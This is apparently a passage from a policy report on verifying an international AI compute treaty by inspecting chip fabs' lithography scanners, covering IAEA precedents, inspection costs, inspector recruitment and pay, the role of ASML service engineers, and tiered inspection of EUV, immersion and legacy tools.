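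The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and lets governments refuse individual inspectors. A government can use this right to exclude particular nationalities or to weaken an inspection team. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, including enrichment specialists. A scanner treaty could limit the number of refusals, or let a government refuse inspectors from a rival country only if it accepted equally qualified inspectors from elsewhere.

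There appears to be no confirmed public case of an IAEA inspector passing a company's designs to a competitor. The best-known theft of centrifuge designs was by an employee of a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme. This record should give companies some reassurance, although a theft by an inspector could have gone undiscovered. But the agency's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists, often on the day member states receive them, which suggests that a compute agency should keep fab data out of the reports it sends to governments.

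Industry can block inspections if it thinks its trade secrets are poorly protected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001. American chemical companies, by contrast, helped shape the rules of the chemical weapons treaty and supported it. A compute agency would do well to involve chipmakers before the text of the inspection agreement is final.

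### Spies among the inspectors

The strongest objection to inspecting fabs is that a rival government would send spies as inspectors. The people best able to recognise an altered scanner are also best able to understand a competitor's process, and they could remember what they saw without photographing it. China would have to admit inspectors to SMIC, and Taiwan to TSMC, knowing that some might report to a foreign intelligence service.

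In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover in the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. Governments had lent many of those inspectors to the UN. The body that replaced the teams hired its inspectors as UN employees, to make them less dependent on their governments. A compute agency should also employ its inspectors directly, even though borrowed experts would be cheaper. It should bar them from working for a chipmaker for some years after they leave, though neither rule would stop a determined intelligence service.

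One reply to the objection is that an inspector would add little to what rivals can already learn from employees who change jobs, customers who visit, and equipment makers' engineers who service the scanners. This is fairly persuasive for layout and throughput, but less so for a Chinese fab that has lost access to many foreign suppliers, or for a company that keeps outsiders away from its newest process.

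A better response is to limit what inspectors see. Scher and colleagues suggest that more sensitive data centres could have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access, and the same could apply to fabs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that inspectors visit data centres only to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips or racks. At a fab, inspectors could check the sensors on a few scanners without seeing any recipes. But chipmakers might suspect that the sensors were listening devices, so both sides would need to examine them before installation.

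In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, since a government may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance will make it less safe. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. For chipmakers, this might mean making military chips in a separate building with its own inspection rules. That building would be an obvious place to hide forbidden production, so it would need strict limits on its size and number of scanners.

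Governments have accepted worse risks than a leak of production data when they wanted a treaty badly enough. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A company's secrets are less dangerous to reveal, but the company has less to gain from the treaty and may want compensation for a leak.

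### Outsiders already inside fabs

Fabs are used to being audited by customers, and carmakers in particular expect their suppliers to pass regular quality audits. These auditors look at process controls and production records, which are close to what a compute agency would want to see. But they come under contract, usually on an agreed date, and the fab wants the customer's business. A customer also has no reason to see another customer's products.

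Export controls provide a closer precedent, because the visitors are foreign officials. The US Commerce Department sends staff to check that buyers abroad are using controlled goods as they promised. In China these checks need the government's cooperation, and for years many stalled. In October 2022 the department announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, the buyer could face restrictions, followed by tighter ones if the delay continued. Checks in China became more frequent soon afterwards. A credible threat to supply can therefore help inspectors gain access, and a compute agency could have similar leverage if ASML would service only the scanners that inspectors had been allowed to see.

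Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also took part in a US programme that let approved fabs in China import controlled equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. To be approved, fabs had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. The United States ended this approval for the three companies' plants at the end of 2025. The programme is good evidence that chipmakers will accept official visits in return for reliable access to equipment, but weaker evidence that they would accept surprise visits or inspectors from a rival power.

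### Cost per fab per year

The estimates below are for an EUV fab with 19 EUV scanners and an immersion fab with 17 immersion scanners. At the hourly values above, and with each scanner available 90% of the time, the EUV fab earns about $15 billion a year and the immersion fab about $5.9 billion. Many immersion fabs make cheaper chips and earn much less.

Light inspection means four one-day visits a year by two inspectors, without stopping any scanners. The fab pays for escorts, at the €600 a day assumed earlier, and for half of one employee's time to prepare declarations. Heavy inspection means 35 surprise visits by two inspectors, with an hour of test exposures on one scanner during each visit, and an eight-hour examination of every scanner once a year. The fab would need about five employees to handle it, at an assumed $150,000 each.

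| Inspection | EUV fab | Share of revenue | Immersion fab | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $0.08 million | 0.0005% | $0.08 million | 0.001% |
| Heavy, with examinations during maintenance | $4.3 million | 0.03% | $2.3 million | 0.04% |
| Heavy, with all scanner time lost | $19.5 million | 0.13% | $8.3 million | 0.14% |

The percentages are more reliable than the dollar amounts. If inspections use 0.1% of a fab's scanner hours and the fab can't make up the time, it loses about 0.1% of its output, whatever a wafer sells for. Staff costs take a larger share of revenue at a small fab. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025) gives a combined output of 60,000 wafers a month for four fabs and a price of up to $30,000 a wafer. At that price, each fab would average about $5.4 billion a year in revenue, and the staff and escorts for heavy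 inspection would still cost only about 0.015% of that.

A leak could easily cost more than the inspections. If heavy inspection created a 1% chance each year of a leak that cost the EUV fab 5% of a year's revenue, the expected loss would be $7.5 million a year. Both percentages are invented, and a chipmaker might put either much higher.

Inspections would also cost far more if they stopped the whole fab. One day without production would cost the EUV fab about $41 million, and the two days that Baker assumes an average nuclear plant loses to inspections each year would cost about $82 million. Chipmakers would therefore want a firm limit on scanner time, just as safeguards agreements limit inspection days. A limit of 0.1% of available scanner hours would give inspectors about 150 hours a year at this fab. Heavy inspection would take only 35 of those hours if the longer examinations took place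 during maintenance.

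## Employment data: who could inspect scanners

A compute agency would need roughly 20 to 45 inspectors for every 1,000 person-days of inspection (PDI) a year. Most could be generalists with about six months of training, because only the checks for alteration and misuse require people who know lithography. The engineers who already service ASML's machines could take over about 60% of the checks confirming that EUV and immersion scanners are still in place. That share would fall to about 50% if a bill now before the US Congress stopped them from servicing immersion scanners in China.

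### Days in the field

In an older article, the IAEA said it had around 385 designated inspectors from about 80 countries. Nuclear Engineering International reported 14,000 field days for 2023, which works out to about 36 days for each of 385 inspectors, close to the OPCW's 34. But the IAEA told applicants for its 2024 intake to expect around 100 days of duty travel a year. At that rate, 140 inspectors could have done all of 2023's field work.

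Some designated inspectors are probably managers or technicians who seldom travel, and duty travel probably includes courses and meetings. Inspectors also do a lot of desk work. IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice for the grade at which most inspectors join, lists almost as many duties at headquarters as in the field. Inspectors review data from remote cameras and seals, write up each visit, help evaluate whole countries, and keep files on particular plants.

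The earlier estimate for an enrichment plant was about 1.6 field days per PDI, so 1,000 PDI take about 1,600 field days. Dividing that by the days each inspector spends in the field gives the number of inspectors needed.

| Field days per inspector a year | Basis | Inspectors for 100 PDI | For 1,000 PDI | For 5,000 PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | IAEA average | 4 | 44 | 222 |
| 80 | Assumed in earlier cost estimates | 2 | 20 | 100 |
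| 100 | IAEA notice to applicants | 2 | 16 | 80 |

The first row is the safer guide to the size of a whole inspectorate, which also needs staff to manage the visits and evaluate the results. The second row suits narrower questions, such as how many extra travelling inspectors a new group of fabs would require. The legal convention of 300 PDI to a person-year would give only about three inspectors for 1,000 PDI.

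The cost of a field day also depends on the row chosen. It rises from the €3,000 used so far to about €6,100 for an inspector who spends 36 days a year in the field, although that inspector would also do more office work.

### Recruitment and training

The IAEA advertised in April 2025 for an inspector training programme that ran from March to August 2026, so recruits could not start inspecting until 16 months after the notice. Training takes up six months of their first contract, which lasts three years. Experienced colleagues usually supervise the first assignments, and each recruit has a mentor for a year.

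The IAEA explained in 2001 that its introductory course first brings recruits to a common level of knowledge because they come from different fields. They learn to audit nuclear accounts, use seals and cameras, and operate measuring instruments. Then they carry out a practice inspection, in recent years at the Dukovany nuclear power plant in the Czech Republic. In 2010 the IAEA described an intensive course of only three months. Scanner inspectors might need less time than nuclear inspectors, since they could skip the nuclear measurements and radiation training.

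Finding somewhere for inspectors to practise could be harder than finding teachers. According to the IAEA's plan for 2022 and 2023, more than 25 of its courses need access to real nuclear plants, which member states lend. A chipmaker would be reluctant to lend a cleanroom running at full capacity. Research lines and ASML's training centres would be easier to borrow, and a treaty could oblige governments to provide a few days a year on a production line.

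The IAEA has hired 15 to 25 inspectors a year from about 250 applicants. An older IAEA photo essay, from when the team had 250 inspectors, gives 20 to 30 a year. At 25 a year, a compute agency would need four years to recruit 100 inspectors and 40 years for 1,000. Scher and Thiergart's assumption that thousands of people would be easy to find therefore looks optimistic, but the IAEA's hiring rate isn't enough evidence to reject it, because the IAEA hires only for the posts its budget allows and turns away at least nine applicants in ten. With more money, it could presumably have hired faster, until it ran out of training places.

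### Which checks need a specialist

A generalist can confirm that scanners are present. Even for inspectors who will measure uranium, the IAEA accepts degrees in international relations and information analysis as well as physics and engineering, with five years of relevant experience.

Former service engineers would be the best recruits, because inspectors checking a scanner for alterations need to have worked on the same type of machine. A generalist with a list of approved parts could spot an undeclared module, but might not recognise a software change that raised throughput, or know whether an engineer's explanation of a repair made sense.

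Checking how scanners are used requires a different specialist, a process engineer who can judge whether the masks, exposures and wafer movements match the declared chips. Most of this work is analysing records, and much of it could be done away from the fab if the operator allowed the data to leave. Software could screen the records first, and the engineer could then examine any that did not match the declaration.

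| Task | Who could do it | Assumed training after recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the scanner present? | Generalist | 3–6 months |
| Has anyone altered it? | Former service engineer | 3–6 months for an experienced engineer, over a year for anyone else |
| Is the fab using it as declared? | Process engineer, with a data analyst | 3–6 months for an experienced engineer, several years for anyone else |

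The specialist's work also takes much longer. One inspector can confirm the presence of all 19 EUV scanners at an average EUV site in about a day. Examining each one for eight hours would take a specialist 152 hours, or about 25 days at six useful hours a day. A specialist with 80 field days a year, or about 50 PDI, could cover two such sites. About ten specialists could therefore cover 20 sites if the treaty required only one full examination a year.

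### Pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The gap is alarming for an agency that wants to inspect AI models. A scanner inspectorate would instead compete for staff with chipmakers and equipment companies, which pay much less than frontier AI companies.

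IAEA salaries are also tax-free, so the last column of the table shows the salary that would leave an employee with the same amount after 30% tax. IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, a notice that closed in May 2026, gives the starting pay for an inspector who works in a laboratory. IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Officer(P4)* gives the starting pay one grade higher, though the job is not an inspector's. IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* gives it for the grade above that.

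| Grade | Base salary | Cost-of-living supplement | Total | Equivalent before 30% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | $71,000 | $35,000 | $107,000 | $152,000 |
| P4 | $86,000 | $48,000 | $134,000 | $192,000 |
| P5 | $103,000 | $54,000 | $157,000 | $224,000 |

Inspectors also get help with rent and school fees, six weeks of leave and a pension. The P3 package would probably be competitive for a mid-career process engineer in Taiwan, Japan or Europe, but it might not be for a senior lithography engineer in the United States, particularly one with company shares.

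Demand for these engineers will probably grow. Chipmakers have complained of shortages for years, and an agency that began hiring while the EUV fleet was expanding would compete with every new fab for the same people.

Higher pay would solve part of this problem quite cheaply, because the agency needs few specialists. Starting ten of them at P4 or P5 instead of P3 would add $0.3 million to $0.5 million a year. Persuading engineers to leave the industry for several years may be harder than matching their salaries.

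### Tenure, loans and conflicts of interest

The OPCW limits its staff to seven years. Such a limit spreads posts among more countries and makes it harder for inspectors to grow close to the companies they visit, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW's limit already causes a brain drain. Under the same limit, an inspectorate of 385 people would have to replace 55 a year, more than twice the 15 to 25 a year that the IAEA has been hiring.

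The IAEA moves inspectors between its divisions instead, partly to keep them impartial. A compute agency could do the same, moving inspectors to a different region about every three years. It would lose some of the site knowledge that proved so valuable at Rokkasho, but it would keep the inspectors' general experience. The OPCW's rule could help a new inspectorate recruit, because about 15 of the OPCW's 103 inspector posts should fall vacant each year if everyone serves the full term. The departing inspectors already know how to run an inspection and would need to learn only about scanners.

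Former fab staff have a conflict of interest. Five companies own nearly all the EUV scanners in production, so an engineer who learned the technology in a fab has probably worked for one of them. The agency could not send that engineer to inspect a former employer, and the employer's competitors would also object to a visit. Former ASML staff, universities and research centres such as imec are better sources of EUV specialists. Former ASML staff may still feel loyal to the company, but the agency would not be inspecting ASML.

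Few specialists would accept a ban on working for chipmakers after leaving the agency unless it compensated them. Compensation of two years' pay at the P3 grade would be about $213,000. Spread over seven years of service, that adds roughly $30,000 a year to the cost of each specialist, or 29% of annual P3 pay. Generalists would need less compensation, since their skills are useful in many other jobs.

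Borrowing engineers from companies for a year or two would avoid the career break and give the agency people with current knowledge. But the engineers would then return to a competitor of the fabs they had inspected, so they are better suited to work away from the fab floor, such as writing procedures and teaching. The IAEA uses experts on loan, whose governments pay them, for its training courses.

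### The engineers already on site

ASML's field engineers install, repair and upgrade the scanners, and they are in large fabs almost every day. ASML sold €8.2 billion of service and upgrades in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and another €5.25 billion in the first half of 2026. Providing the 2025 services cost €4 billion, more than 20 times the IAEA's annual budget for nuclear verification.

These costs give a rough idea of how many people do the work. Much of the €4 billion must have gone to parts and upgrade kits. If a quarter to a third paid for staff at €120,000 each, ASML would have had about 8,400 to 11,200 support employees, or one to two for every machine in use. The true number could be well outside this range and still be many times larger than any inspectorate a treaty is likely to create.

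An engineer who opens a scanner to replace a part can see its serial number, installed options and error history. Remote diagnostics can add a record of how the machine behaved between visits, if the fab allows the data to leave the building. ASML says its support engineers now use AI diagnostics to make preventive maintenance more efficient. Orders for parts that wear out with use could also provide a rough check on total exposures, because ordering far more than the fab's declared output requires could indicate undeclared production.

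Engineers learn much less about what the exposures are for. The masks and chip designs belong to the fab and its customers, and an engineer can replace a laser module without access to either. Engineers who help a fab tune its process see more, but only for the layers they are working on.

Using these engineers would avoid most of the agency's recruitment problem. They already have the skills that alteration checks require, which a new recruit might need a year or more to learn, and fabs already trust them in the cleanroom. They also visit often enough to discover a missing scanner within weeks, whereas with annual inspections it could go unnoticed for most of a year. If an engineer spent ten minutes a month confirming each scanner's identity and position, a site with 17 to 19 scanners would need only 34 to 38 extra hours of work a year, costing about €2,500.

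### Objections to vendor inspectors

As an inspector, ASML would be reporting on its own customers. It would not want to accuse a chipmaker and risk losing service revenue, about half of which was gross profit in 2025. China should provide about 20% of the company's sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML forecasts total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion, so China's share would be nearly €9 billion, about 50 times the IAEA's annual verification budget. ASML would also be checking its own sales records, so it might fail to report a machine that it had sold or moved improperly.

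Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that reports from ASML engineers went only to a neutral agency. ASML is a Dutch company with large American operations, and both governments restrict what it can sell to China. Since October 2022, US rules have also kept American citizens from supporting advanced fabs there.

The engineers could also risk arrest. Many are citizens of the country where they work, and sending details of a strategic factory to a foreign body could look like espionage. A local employee of a Dutch company lacks the legal immunity that IAEA inspectors have for their official work. Even where there was no risk of arrest, a fab that regarded engineers as informers might show them less and delay calling them when a machine behaved oddly, which could make both the reports and the scanners less reliable.

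Coverage would also be incomplete. Nikon and Canon would need separate agreements with the agency, and Chinese toolmakers would report on Chinese fabs, probably under pressure from their government. Many owners of old machines repair them themselves or hire independent firms, so ASML's staff may not have seen those machines for years.

### Servicing in China in late 2026

The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would make the partial gap in China nearly complete. Members of both US parties introduced it in April 2026. It would ban exports of immersion scanners to China and servicing of those already there, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, fault diagnosis, software updates, training and help with tuning a process, whether on site or remote.

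The MATCH Act would give US allies 150 days to adopt matching controls on chip equipment, after which the United States could impose its own on their companies. The rules would affect Nikon and Canon. 葉 (2026) reported on 5 December, in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, that Congress was trying to add the bill to the annual defence act and vote before the holiday recess.

For now, ASML can service many of its machines in China. The Netherlands requires export licences for EUV scanners and some immersion models, but has not imposed the blanket ban proposed in the US bill. The Dutch government opposes the bill and intends to lobby Washington not to enforce it if it passes. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily Online, reports that Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise".

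About 343 ASML immersion scanners are in China, roughly a fifth of the estimated world total. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that other technicians could take over their maintenance and that the West would permanently lose its influence over the machines. He has a commercial reason to say so, but his point holds for verification. Once Chinese firms can keep the scanners running themselves, ASML's engineers can't give an inspection agency access, and threatening to withhold service no longer puts pressure on fabs that refuse inspection. A scanner treaty that relied on vendors would need an exemption from any ban on servicing these scanners, preferably before Chinese fabs learned to maintain them without vendors.

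### Making vendor reports credible

Joint visits would meet more of these objections than any other arrangement. An agency inspector would attend scheduled maintenance, and the ASML engineer would open the machine and explain its parts while the inspector recorded the findings. Because the engineer would file no report, there would be less reason to treat engineers as informers, and the agency could use their skill without relying on their word. However, joint visits would save little travel, and the fab would know the date in advance. They would suit the annual search for alterations better than the frequent checks that scanners are present.

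For presence checks, the agency could take routine reports from the vendor and repeat some of the checks itself on unpredictable dates. If a fab bribed or intimidated the vendor's engineers, they would probably file several false reports from that site, so the agency should choose sites to visit rather than individual scanners. It should also visit soon after a fab cancels scheduled service or a machine stops sending data. The owner might have moved the scanner, or might only have changed contractors.

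A legal duty to report would protect engineers better than a voluntary scheme. Every vendor would have to send the same short record after every service visit, listing the scanner's serial number, location and installed options. Because every visit would be reported, a report would not be an accusation, and no engineer would have to decide whether to make one. The treaty would also have to make these records lawful in each country and protect the people who filed them.

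In other industries, firms paid by the companies they check have similar duties. American auditors who find evidence of a crime must tell the client's management and board, and eventually the regulator if the company fails to act. Many governments let classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards for ships, carry out official safety surveys at the shipowner's expense. Port inspectors board some of the ships and can detain any that do not match their certificates.

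Both systems have failed at times. Auditors have approved the accounts of fraudulent companies, and after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the society that had certified it partly responsible. Both systems are also weakened because clients can look for a more lenient auditor or society. A fab cannot do that with EUV scanners, since only ASML makes them, so a reporting duty should work better there. Owners of legacy tools can choose between repair firms, so a reporting duty could lead them to use firms outside the treaty.

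The IAEA already shares some technical work with national and regional authorities. It reports that, over the year to June 2025, they supplied cameras for joint use, helped maintain equipment and wrote software for reviewing data. This is only a partial precedent for involving vendors, because those authorities are public bodies and the IAEA still draws its own conclusions. A compute agency should likewise treat a vendor's record as evidence and reach its own conclusions.

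### The share vendors could take over

The estimate below covers only ASML and starts from the fleet figures for the end of 2026. The shares of machines that ASML's engineers see regularly are guesses. They are highest for EUV scanners, which depend most on the manufacturer, and lowest for legacy tools.

| Class | All scanners | Made by ASML | Share of these that ASML sees regularly | Scanners covered | Covered without immersion service in China |
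|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 375 | 375 | 95% | 360 | 360 |
| Immersion DUV | 1,700 | 1,500 | 90% | 1,350 | 1,040 |
| Legacy | 6,475 | 4,475 | 50% | 2,240 | 2,240 |
| **All** | **8,550** | **6,350** | | **3,950** | **3,640** |

ASML's engineers could therefore report on about 82% of EUV and immersion scanners, or 67% if they lost access to immersion scanners in China. If the agency wanted four presence checks a year and kept one for its own inspectors, vendors would do three quarters of the checks on the scanners they cover. That is 62% of all presence checks on EUV and immersion scanners, or 50% without access to immersion scanners in China. Across all scanner classes, vendors would do about a third of the checks. That share would be slightly lower if the MATCH Act passed in its present form, because the bill would also restrict service on other equipment at some Chinese fabs.

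The saving would come mostly from travel. Cutting the number of one-day visits by two inspectors from four a year to one would save 18 field days a year at each site, worth about €54,000 at €3,000 a day, and would take about €2,500 of engineers' time. The agency would get the full saving only if ASML covered every scanner at the site that the treaty includes. If a fab also had a few Nikon immersion scanners and Nikon had no agreement with the agency, inspectors would still have to make all four trips.

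## Technical evidence for inspecting some tools and sites less

A compute agency could inspect about 750 of the world's 850 scanner sites very lightly, because they have only legacy tools, which can't make competitive AI chips. It would have to inspect immersion DUV scanners more closely, because SMIC, which has no EUV scanners, is making the processors for roughly a million Huawei AI chips in 2026. Printing the finest layers of those processors would take only about two to eight immersion scanners running full time.

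### How the IAEA grades its effort

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists each material's significant quantity, the time needed to convert it into bomb parts and the timeliness goal that follows.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
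| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Governments can also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. Paragraph 37 of the model safeguards agreement allows exemptions for up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium, weighted by enrichment, and up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Each limit covers the whole country, so a government can't get a larger exemption by splitting its stock among sites.

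Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine safeguards. In mid-2025, 13 countries still had the original version, which excuses them from giving the IAEA an initial list of their material and suspends the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about these countries. Even the lightest inspection of scanners should therefore include a full list of machines and a right to visit.

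The IAEA also adjusts its effort country by country. Its analysts map each route by which a government could get a bomb and estimate how long it would take. They class a route as near term if it takes up to two years, medium term if it takes two to five, and long term beyond that. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times. Shorter routes, and those that use more sensitive material, get more frequent and intensive checks.

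In all of these practices, an item gets more attention the more it shortens the path to a weapon. The equivalent for a scanner is how much sooner it would let a government make a dangerous number of AI chips.

### What each class can make

The important measure is pitch, the distance from the start of one printed line to the start of the next. A scanner that prints 38 nm features can print lines at a pitch of about 76 nm, because each line needs a gap of similar width beside it.

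Fabs can get below that limit without a better scanner. They print a line, coat both of its sides with a thin film and remove the original, which leaves two narrower lines. Repeating the process gives four. Immersion tools can reach a pitch of about 38 nm by doubling and 19 nm by quadrupling. However, the fab needs further exposures to cut the lines to length, and each extra step can add defects.

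| Class | Finest chips in production | Exposures | Effect on yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 2 nm generation | About 20 EUV exposures a wafer at 3 nm | Baseline |
| Immersion DUV | 7 nm class, approaching 5 nm | Up to 34 at 7 nm, where EUV needs 9 | Perhaps half as many good large dies |
| Legacy | 65 nm, or 45 nm with double exposure | One or two for the finest layers | Small, but finer generations are out of reach |

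The yield estimate for immersion starts from a calculation by the research group Epoch AI. If 70% of the 137 mm² phone processors a fab makes work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies (single pieces of silicon cut from the wafer) working. By the same formula, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work. In a mature process with an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 67% of 400 mm² dies would work, about twice as many.

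Legacy tools are much further behind. Intel's 45 nm process, which used dry scanners, had about 3 million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's newest process has 113 million. A fab with only legacy tools would need more than 30 times as much silicon for the same number of transistors, and the chips would use far more power.

### What Chinese fabs have made without EUV

SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips in 2022 and has since improved the process twice. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which is made with the third version, N+3, and measured its layers with an electron microscope. N+3 fits slightly more transistors into the same area than TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV.

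| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | In production |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In production |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Projected |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Projected |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | In production |

The finest metal layer in N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which Ahmad and Wagner say is consistent with pitch quadrupling. TSMC needs only pitch doubling for N6. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also identifies the chip's process as N+3 and finds it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

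Public claims about SMIC's yield are of little use. *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* (PhoneArena) repeats a claim of 20% for a 5 nm-class process. Wccftech covers a rumour of 60% to 70% that another source disputes. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects "significant yield challenges" but gives no figure.

Shipments are better evidence. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If each product contained a 140 mm² processor and 70% of the processors SMIC made worked, SMIC would have needed 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month.

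Estimates of China's total advanced capacity differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report that puts the whole country at fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The estimates may cover different processes, but even the lower figure is enough to make a large number of AI chips.

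Other companies are also gaining the ability to make such chips. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now make 7 nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Huawei is building its own fabs.

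Scanners may soon be made in China too. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) covers a report that a Chinese manufacturer will deliver about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A register that relied on ASML's sales records would omit them.

### How few scanners an AI programme needs

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 1.07 million of them would be Ascend 950s, each containing two processor dies of about 400 mm² that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. An Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the Ascend 950s together would equal about 540,000 H100s, enough for five clusters of 100,000.

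The number of scanners needed to print those processors follows from the 35% yield and from the production rates used earlier for an immersion tool:

- A wafer holds about 143 dies, of which 50 work, enough for 25 chips.
- 1.07 million chips ÷ 25 = about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month.
- 150 exposures an hour × 648 hours = about 97,000 exposures a month for each scanner.
- 97,000 ÷ 50 exposures per wafer = about 1,900 wafers a month.
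- 3,600 ÷ 1,900 = about two scanners.

The 50 exposures are an assumption that allows for N+3 being harder to make than the original 7 nm processes. If yield and scanner output were both half as high, about eight scanners would be needed, still only about 2% of the ASML immersion scanners in China. Patel and colleagues likewise calculate that SMIC could make more than a million AI dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

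The strongest argument for inspecting immersion scanners less is economic. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that further progress without EUV is unlikely to be profitable, because it means larger dies, lower yields and longer production times. Huawei's total output in 2026 will also be less than 4% of Nvidia's. But a government with a secret AI programme would not need to make a profit or outproduce Nvidia. The evidence therefore justifies inspecting immersion scanners somewhat less than EUV scanners, but not excluding them from inspection.

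### Which sites matter most

Leading logic fabs need the closest attention, whether they use EUV or immersion tools. They already have the masks, trained staff and etching equipment, so they could make forbidden chips in the time it takes to complete one production run.

Fabs that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips, can matter as much as logic fabs. HBM, not logic, currently limits Huawei's output, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese-made HBM. The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, should increase its output from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Like SMIC, it must be doing this without EUV.

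Restricting HBM would not stop all AI chip production. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, which suits only some AI work. Scanner checks are also a poor way to measure HBM output, because the same machines print ordinary memory. Inspectors could more easily count finished HBM stacks at the plants that assemble them.

Mature fabs with a few immersion tools would take longer to start making advanced chips, because they would have to add equipment and learn a new process. Hua Hong shows that a company can do this, particularly with a licence from one that already has. Most plants that process 200 mm wafers have only legacy tools and are much less of a concern.

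Research lines are harder to classify because they make few chips, but their results can speed up development at every other fab. Shilov (2026), in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, reports working transistors of the type that Samsung uses at 3 nm, though a full production process is still years away. An agency should therefore ask what a research line is developing, as well as how many wafers it can process.

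### Three tiers

The criteria below depend mainly on which scanners a site has, and inspectors can see those for themselves. It is harder to establish what a fab makes, but the agency could check some of this by buying chips and cutting them open, as Ahmad and Wagner did. The number of sites is a rough estimate that assumes about 15 sites without EUV make advanced logic or HBM.

| | Full | Intermediate | Light |
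|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | Any EUV scanner, or immersion scanners at a fab that makes 7 nm or finer logic or dies for HBM | Any other site with an immersion scanner | Legacy tools only |
| **Estimated sites** | 35 | 65 | 750 |
| **Detection goal** | 1 month | 6 months | Over a year |
| **Declarations** | Daily record of masks and exposures | Monthly totals, and notice of new etching equipment | Annual list of scanners |
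| **Random visits** | 35 a year | 4 a year | 5% of sites each year |
| **Specialist examinations** | Every EUV and immersion scanner each year | Four scanners a year | None |
| **PDI per site a year** | About 95 | About 14 | 0.1 on average |

The full package takes 95 PDI, with 70 for random visits by two inspectors each time and 25 for the examinations. This is within the 70 to 125 PDI estimated for a commercial enrichment plant. At that level of effort, a resident team could cost less than repeated visits.

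Four visits a year are enough for the intermediate tier only if converting a mature fab takes a long time. If conversion took six months, inspectors would have a 94% chance of visiting at least once during that time. If the fab could already make advanced chips and needed only a month for a forbidden run, the chance would fall to 29%. The six-month figure is an assumption, and the agency should revise it if other fabs turn out to convert faster.

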